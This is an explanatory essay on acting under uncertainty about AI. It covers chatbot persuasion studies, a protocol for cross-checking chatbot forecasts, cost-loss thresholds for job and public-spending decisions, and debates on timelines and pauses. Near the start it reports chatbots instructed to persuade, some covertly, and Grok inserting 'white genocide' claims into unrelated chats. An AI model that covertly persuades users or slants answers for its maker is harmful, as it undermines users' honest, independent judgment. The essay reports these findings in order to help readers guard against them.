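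A chatbot can argue for a claim whether or not the claim is true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments in which participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a chatbot instructed to argue either for it or against it. The chatbots could talk people both into and out of such theories.

Persuasion matters less when the subject seldom comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people were given a chatbot to use in everyday life. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. After eight weeks, this had moved support by about 1 percentage point, a change that chance could explain. A single openly persuasive conversation moved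 it by 21 points. The subject never came up for 40% of the covert group, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics. Someone who consults a chatbot about AI lacks this protection because they raise the subject themselves.

An ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to win the argument, but its maker can add that instruction. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Makers also have an interest in what users believe about AI's power, safety and regulation. This is a reason for care, but none of these experiments tested whether chatbots slant their answers about AI in their makers' favour, so that bias is not established.

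Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 participants that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved how much the AI changed their views, without significantly lowering their trust in AI generally. Resistance isn't always an improvement, though, because a person who moves half as far in response to a sound argument ends up further from the truth than they otherwise would.

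### A protocol for consulting a chatbot

A reader who fears that AI will cause mass unemployment could start with a precise question, such as whether the official US unemployment rate will reach 6% in any month from January 2027 to December 2028.

| Step | On the example question | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Write down your own estimate and reasons, and keep them private | "40%, because AI is replacing junior staff" | Adopting an answer without having thought about it |
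| Ask neutrally, in a new conversation with memory switched off | "What is the chance that the rate will reach 6%?" | Agreement with the user |
| Ask for the best case on each side | "Give the three strongest arguments that it will and that it won't, and the evidence that would most weaken each" | A one-sided choice of arguments |
| Reverse the framing in another new conversation | "What is the chance that the rate will stay below 6% in every month?" | Effects of wording |
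| Demand sources and open them | "Link the official figures and the study behind each argument" | False, outdated or misreported facts |
| Repeat with models from other makers | The same prompts in the same order | One maker's interest, and one model's errors |

Suppose the chatbot answers 22% to the neutral question and 68% to the reversed one. The two answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to only 90%. The second answer implies a 32% chance of a yes, and the midpoint between 22% and 32% is 27%. If models from two other companies give 18% and 30% by the same method, the average of the three is 25%, well below the reader's own 40%.

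Instead of simply adopting the 25%, the reader should find out which argument accounts for the difference. Perhaps the chatbot cites the finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected. Opening the source would show that this concerns one age group in certain jobs, and a large fall there can leave the national rate almost unchanged. If the reader's 40% rested mainly on that finding, they have good reason to lower it, perhaps to 30%. An ordinary recession could also push the rate to 6%, so even a correct forecast wouldn't show what AI had done to jobs.

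A chatbot can usefully criticize the reader's reasoning. It has less of a cue to agree if the reader presents that reasoning as a colleague's and asks for the weakest step. A good objection will still look good after the reader has checked the facts it relies on.

Agreement among three AI models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts, because the models have learned from much of the same text. Some developers of AI forecasters deliberately combine models that tend to make different mistakes. Comparing models from different makers also doesn't correct for an interest that all the makers share, such as a preference for light regulation. On questions where they share an interest, the reader also needs arguments from people who don't sell AI.

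## Acting on a view that is still uncertain

Revising an estimate from 40% to 30% may not change what a person should do. To decide whether to take a precaution, they only need to know whether the probability is above or below some threshold. The threshold depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how much harm it would prevent, so it is worth working out before spending more time on the probability.

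### The threshold rule

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L* if some harmful event happened. Anyone who takes the precaution pays *C* whatever happens. Anyone who doesn't take it has a chance *p* of losing *L*, which is an expected loss of *pL*. The precaution therefore pays when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss it would prevent is greater than its cost divided by that loss. *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (Carter, 1972) credits this rule to Thompson and Brier, who published it in 1955. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking whenever the forecast probability is above 10%. A governor facing those costs should evacuate a city if the chance of a hurricane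 hitting it is above 10%, even if the hurricane will probably miss.

Doctors need to be much more certain of a diagnosis for some treatments than for others. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat a patient for malaria even when it isn't very probable, because malaria can kill quickly. But they want to be almost certain that a patient has cancer before they start chemotherapy, because it is so toxic.

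If a precaution averts only part of the loss, *L* is only that part. The rule gives the lowest average cost over many similar decisions, but a low average is little help to someone whom one bad outcome would ruin. Carter notes that people with little capital should take precautions more often than they would under the rule.

### Deciding about a job

A bookkeeper who earns $60,000 a year might worry that she will lose her job to AI. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used American social security records to measure the earnings men lost after mass layoffs. Over the next 20 years, the laid-off men lost an average of 1.4 years of their old earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For the bookkeeper, that would be $84,000 or $168,000.

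She is considering two precautions, with invented costs. An evening course would cost $600 and reduce her loss by a quarter. Retraining for a different occupation would cost $60,000, mostly in lost pay, and prevent the whole loss.

| Precaution | Job market | Loss averted | Threshold | Worth it at 5%? | Worth it at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening course | Good | $21,000 | 2.9% | Yes | Yes |
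| Evening course | Bad | $42,000 | 1.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining | Good | $84,000 | 71% | No | No |
| Retraining | Bad | $168,000 | 36% | No | Yes |

Two bookkeepers who put the risk at 5% and 50% should both take the course, so arguing over who is right doesn't help them with that decision. They should make different choices about retraining only if they expect any job loss to come in a bad market. The argument is then worth having, but it wouldn't be if both estimates were close to 36%. Someone at 38% who wrongly decides against retraining gives up an expected $3,840, which is small next to the $60,000 cost of retraining.

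The job market matters here as much as the probability. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that AI could displace up to 9% of workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). They found that companies have historically saved most automation layoffs for recessions, which makes the larger loss more realistic. At 9%, the course is clearly worthwhile but retraining is not. But that figure is an average over all workers, and a bookkeeper's risk may be much higher.

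The bookkeeper also needs to estimate how likely AI is to disrupt bookkeeping, which is a different question from how likely it is to cause mass unemployment. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, but equally confident that it will disrupt many occupations. Someone who agrees with him could still have good reason to take the course.

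### Deciding about public money

The same rule applies to public spending. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

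Suppose a government proposes to spend 1% of GDP a year for 20 years on making AI safer. If GDP per head is $90,000, that costs each person $18,000 in total, ignoring growth and interest. Suppose also that the programme would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone in that time. If that risk is *p* and a life is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth *p* × 0.1 × $10 million, or *p* × $1 million, to each person. This exceeds the cost if *p* is above 1.8%, so voters who put the risk at 5% and voters who put it at 50% should both support the programme.

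A voter who puts the risk at 0.12%, as the median sceptic did in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, should oppose the programme. But that voter should support one that costs a hundredth as much if it would remove even 2% of the risk.

The programme's effectiveness is the least well-supported number in this calculation. If the programme would remove only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to 18%, and the voters at 5% and 50% should disagree. Jones's full model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the scenarios he considered, even without placing any value on future generations, but this result also depends on how effective the spending is. Voters at 5% and 50% would often do better to investigate whether a particular programme works than to debate the size of the risk.

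### Planning for a wide range of dates

Some choices depend on when advanced AI arrives, and a single date is a poor guide to them. Toby Ord argues in *Broad timelines* that people should plan for a wide spread of dates, rather than just for early or late arrival. Well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and many of them have wide ranges themselves. In the spring, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI gave 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later ones. Planning only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability in his forecast.

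Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. If it arrives in 2035, the leading companies, governments and public mood may be different by then, so he advises against tailoring every plan to present conditions.

He also thinks people give up too easily on slow projects. He once assumed there was no time to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have an effect. But he gives only a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would have had without that risk. A quick report worth a third as much as the book without that risk would have only 33% of that value. Even if the chance of transformative AI within five years were 60%, the book would keep 40% and still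 be the better choice.

One commenter on the essay agreed that the range of arrival dates should be wide but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival, because their work would matter more in that case. Fewer people would be working on the problem, and it would be easier to target because the companies and methods would resemble today's.

On the blog Multiplier, tlevin applied this argument to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make each working year 40% more useful until 2036. With a deadline at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, since seven ordinary years are worth the same as five years at 1.4 times the value. The table shows how the answer changes when tlevin assumes the important decisions about AI are spread over many years, and then counts early work three times as heavily and work after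 2036 a third as heavily.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The degree is worth taking under the first set of shares, because the student misses 15 points and gains 18 (40% of 45). Under the second set, the student would miss 44 points to gain about 17, and should start work now. The threefold weight is a rough figure that tlevin admits may be totally wrong, but any weight above 1.2 on the years before 2029 makes the degree a bad choice.

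Even that much extra weight may be justified only for some kinds of work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that people have more time to build up money, staff and understanding if advanced AI arrives later. It concludes that direct work against an AI takeover probably has the most effect if advanced AI arrives towards the early end of a 2–10 year range, and that funding for such work probably has the most effect if it arrives towards the late end. Work on making a future without a takeover go better probably has the most effect if advanced AI takes more than ten years to arrive.

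Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that work to prepare for advanced AI arriving early has advantages and that governments still do too little of it. He objects only to everyone preparing for the same date, and would rather different people specialise in different dates. Most lay readers don't work on AI safety, so the reason to give early dates extra weight seldom applies to them, but they too can avoid planning for only one date. A parent, for example, can teach a teenager to use AI now and still save for university.

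### Do better dates help anyone decide?

Some people who worry about AI think the question of when it will arrive gets too much attention. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that the danger has clearly been too high and too close for at least two years, and that a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile. She has seen people drop projects that would peak in 2029 for faster ones that were worse. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, and she says this demand makes sense whether AI comes early or late.

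Commenters on her essay agreed that people shouldn't change their plans every month, but several thought it still matters when advanced AI arrives. According to tlevin, the timing affects whether the current US administration will make the key decisions, whether a long degree is worth the time away, and when philanthropists should spend their money. Benjamin Todd added that most people outside this small community haven't heard the case for early arrival. A later post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests that the remaining disagreement about risk and policy is "secretly still mostly about timelines".

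David Manheim sided with Elmore on policy. He wrote that a country facing 90% unemployment needs the same policies whether the unemployment is five or seven years away. But his example favors her side because the two dates are so close, and the difference between 5 years and 30 would change many plans. Readers can ask whether moving the date by ten years would change anything they do this year, and can stop following the forecasts if it wouldn't.

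The forecaster Nuño Sempere makes a related complaint in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. He argues that forecasts are most useful when someone needs them for a particular decision, which is seldom the case for AI forecasts. Someone deciding whether to found a company could look at how often new companies succeed, how often their friends' companies did, and how likely each step is, then compare the likely earnings with those from staying in a job. By contrast, one AI forecasting tournament began with questions about how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030 and what share of US GDP would come from software.

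Sempere suggests asking whether a particular line of safety research will succeed or whether funders will renew a particular grant, though he concedes that such questions may be harder to score. The criticism is fair to much of the field, although a general question can still be useful to many people with different decisions to make. A lay reader can avoid the problem by starting from the decision they face. The bookkeeper can ask "How likely is my employer to cut my job within five years?" and compare the answer with 2.9% and 36%, whereas "When will AGI arrive?" is of little use to her.

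### When even the direction is unclear

The threshold rule assumes that the precaution helps. People who want to slow down or speed up AI development can't take that for granted, because either change could make a catastrophe more likely.

Michael Dickens, another commenter on Elmore's essay, thinks slowing down is the plan that works in the largest number of possible futures. More time could help safety researchers and governments. But Forethought notes that slowing down would also probably give authoritarian countries more influence over advanced AI, and would prolong a period in which early AI may make pandemics or wars more likely. Ord, who favours a moratorium on superintelligence, accepts that one could provoke a backlash, or leave many developers just below the limit with large stocks of computing power, ready to race when it ends. But a moratorium could also become normal and easier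 to maintain.

Even supporters of a pause disagree about when to ask for one. Carl Shulman has argued that pushing too early may spoil the chance of a pause when it matters most. Elmore replies that people need time to get used to the idea. In the mathematical model of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the effect of a pause depends on when it starts and how productive safety research is. Under one cap on monthly risk, a pause works only if it starts between 8.5 and 16.7 months into a full-speed takeoff, and under the strictest cap, no starting date works.

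A country's best choice also depends on what its rivals do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a case in which two states would rather both pause than race, but each fears that the other will keep racing alone.

People who are equally worried about AI can rightly support different policies. Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points if researchers used the time well, but raise it by 3 points if it mainly let less careful developers catch up. The slowdown is then a good idea only if the chance that researchers would use the time well is above 3/7, or about 43%. Two people who both put the overall risk at 50% could therefore disagree about the slowdown if one put that chance at 60% and the other at 30%.

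Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*. James Lenman, in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), argued that most of an action's effects lie in a future nobody can foresee, so nobody can know which action will have the best results. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), answered that many unknown effects cancel out. Helping a stranger across the road could change who is born a century from now, but nobody has more reason to expect a tyrant than a great doctor. Slowing AI fits her description of the hard cases, in which there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them.

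Some philosophers say that a person in this position should use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If the range for the slowdown helping runs from 30% to 60%, it includes the 43% threshold, so on one version of this view neither choice is better. Critics reply that people still have to act, and that even a shaky best guess is better than no guide. In practice, the two views differ least when the guess is close to the threshold. At 45%, the slowdown's expected benefit is only 0.15 points, so the choice makes little difference on average, and finding out more could bring a much larger benefit.

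For someone at 50%, the slowdown has an expected benefit of 0.5 points. If a trial could first show for certain whether it would help, they would support it only if it did, and a half chance of cutting the risk by 4 points gives an expected benefit of 2 points. No real trial is that informative, but a small one can still be worth having. For example, governments could test whether inspectors can verify a limit on a few data centres before agreeing to a global one. Other steps make sense in either case. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* camps both consider rapid improvement in secret dangerous, so a rule requiring companies to disclose it should appeal to both.

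A temporary step isn't always easy to reverse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which a lagging developer would need 12 months to catch up at the start, but only 5.7 months after two years of full compliance. In its baseline case, the latest workable date for a review is about month 19. Ord distinguishes a pause, after which development resumes automatically, from a moratorium, which lasts until society decides to lift it. People who support either should say in advance what evidence would make them end it.

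The bookkeeper can also decide in advance what would make her retrain. Suppose she puts her risk at 30%, too low to justify retraining, but sees a one-in-three chance that news over the next two years will raise her estimate to 60%. Otherwise, she expects it to fall to 15%. At 60%, retraining would be worth an expected $40,800 after its cost, so waiting with a plan to retrain in that case is worth about $13,600 now, less the risk of losing her job in the meantime. A drop in advertised bookkeeping jobs could warn her sooner than the national unemployment rate. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

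### Common failures

Waiting for more certainty makes sense when useful evidence is on its way and it will still be possible to act later. Ord thinks uncertainty about transformative AI probably won't clear up until it is nearly here, when only the crudest responses will be possible. Workers face a similar problem. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs still expects the wave to come, but later. If it comes with a recession, anyone who waits for it before taking a course will be looking for work alongside many others.

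One mistake is to treat a small probability as zero. Ord compares governments that assume AI will come late to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Much smaller yearly risks matter too, because they add up over time. The opposite mistake is to claim that a loss would be so large that any chance of it, however small, justifies any sacrifice. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object to one argument from the value of future generations because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

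**Acting on the most vivid scenario.** A detailed story can feel more likely than it is, and headlines usually feature the most dramatic one. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes three levels of disruption that Anthropic outlined for the US job market, but does not predict that the one in the headline will happen. Even if the bookkeeper took that scenario as certain and assumed she faced the average risk, her chance of losing her job would be 20%. That is more than enough to justify a $600 course, but well below the 36% that would justify giving up a year's pay to retrain.
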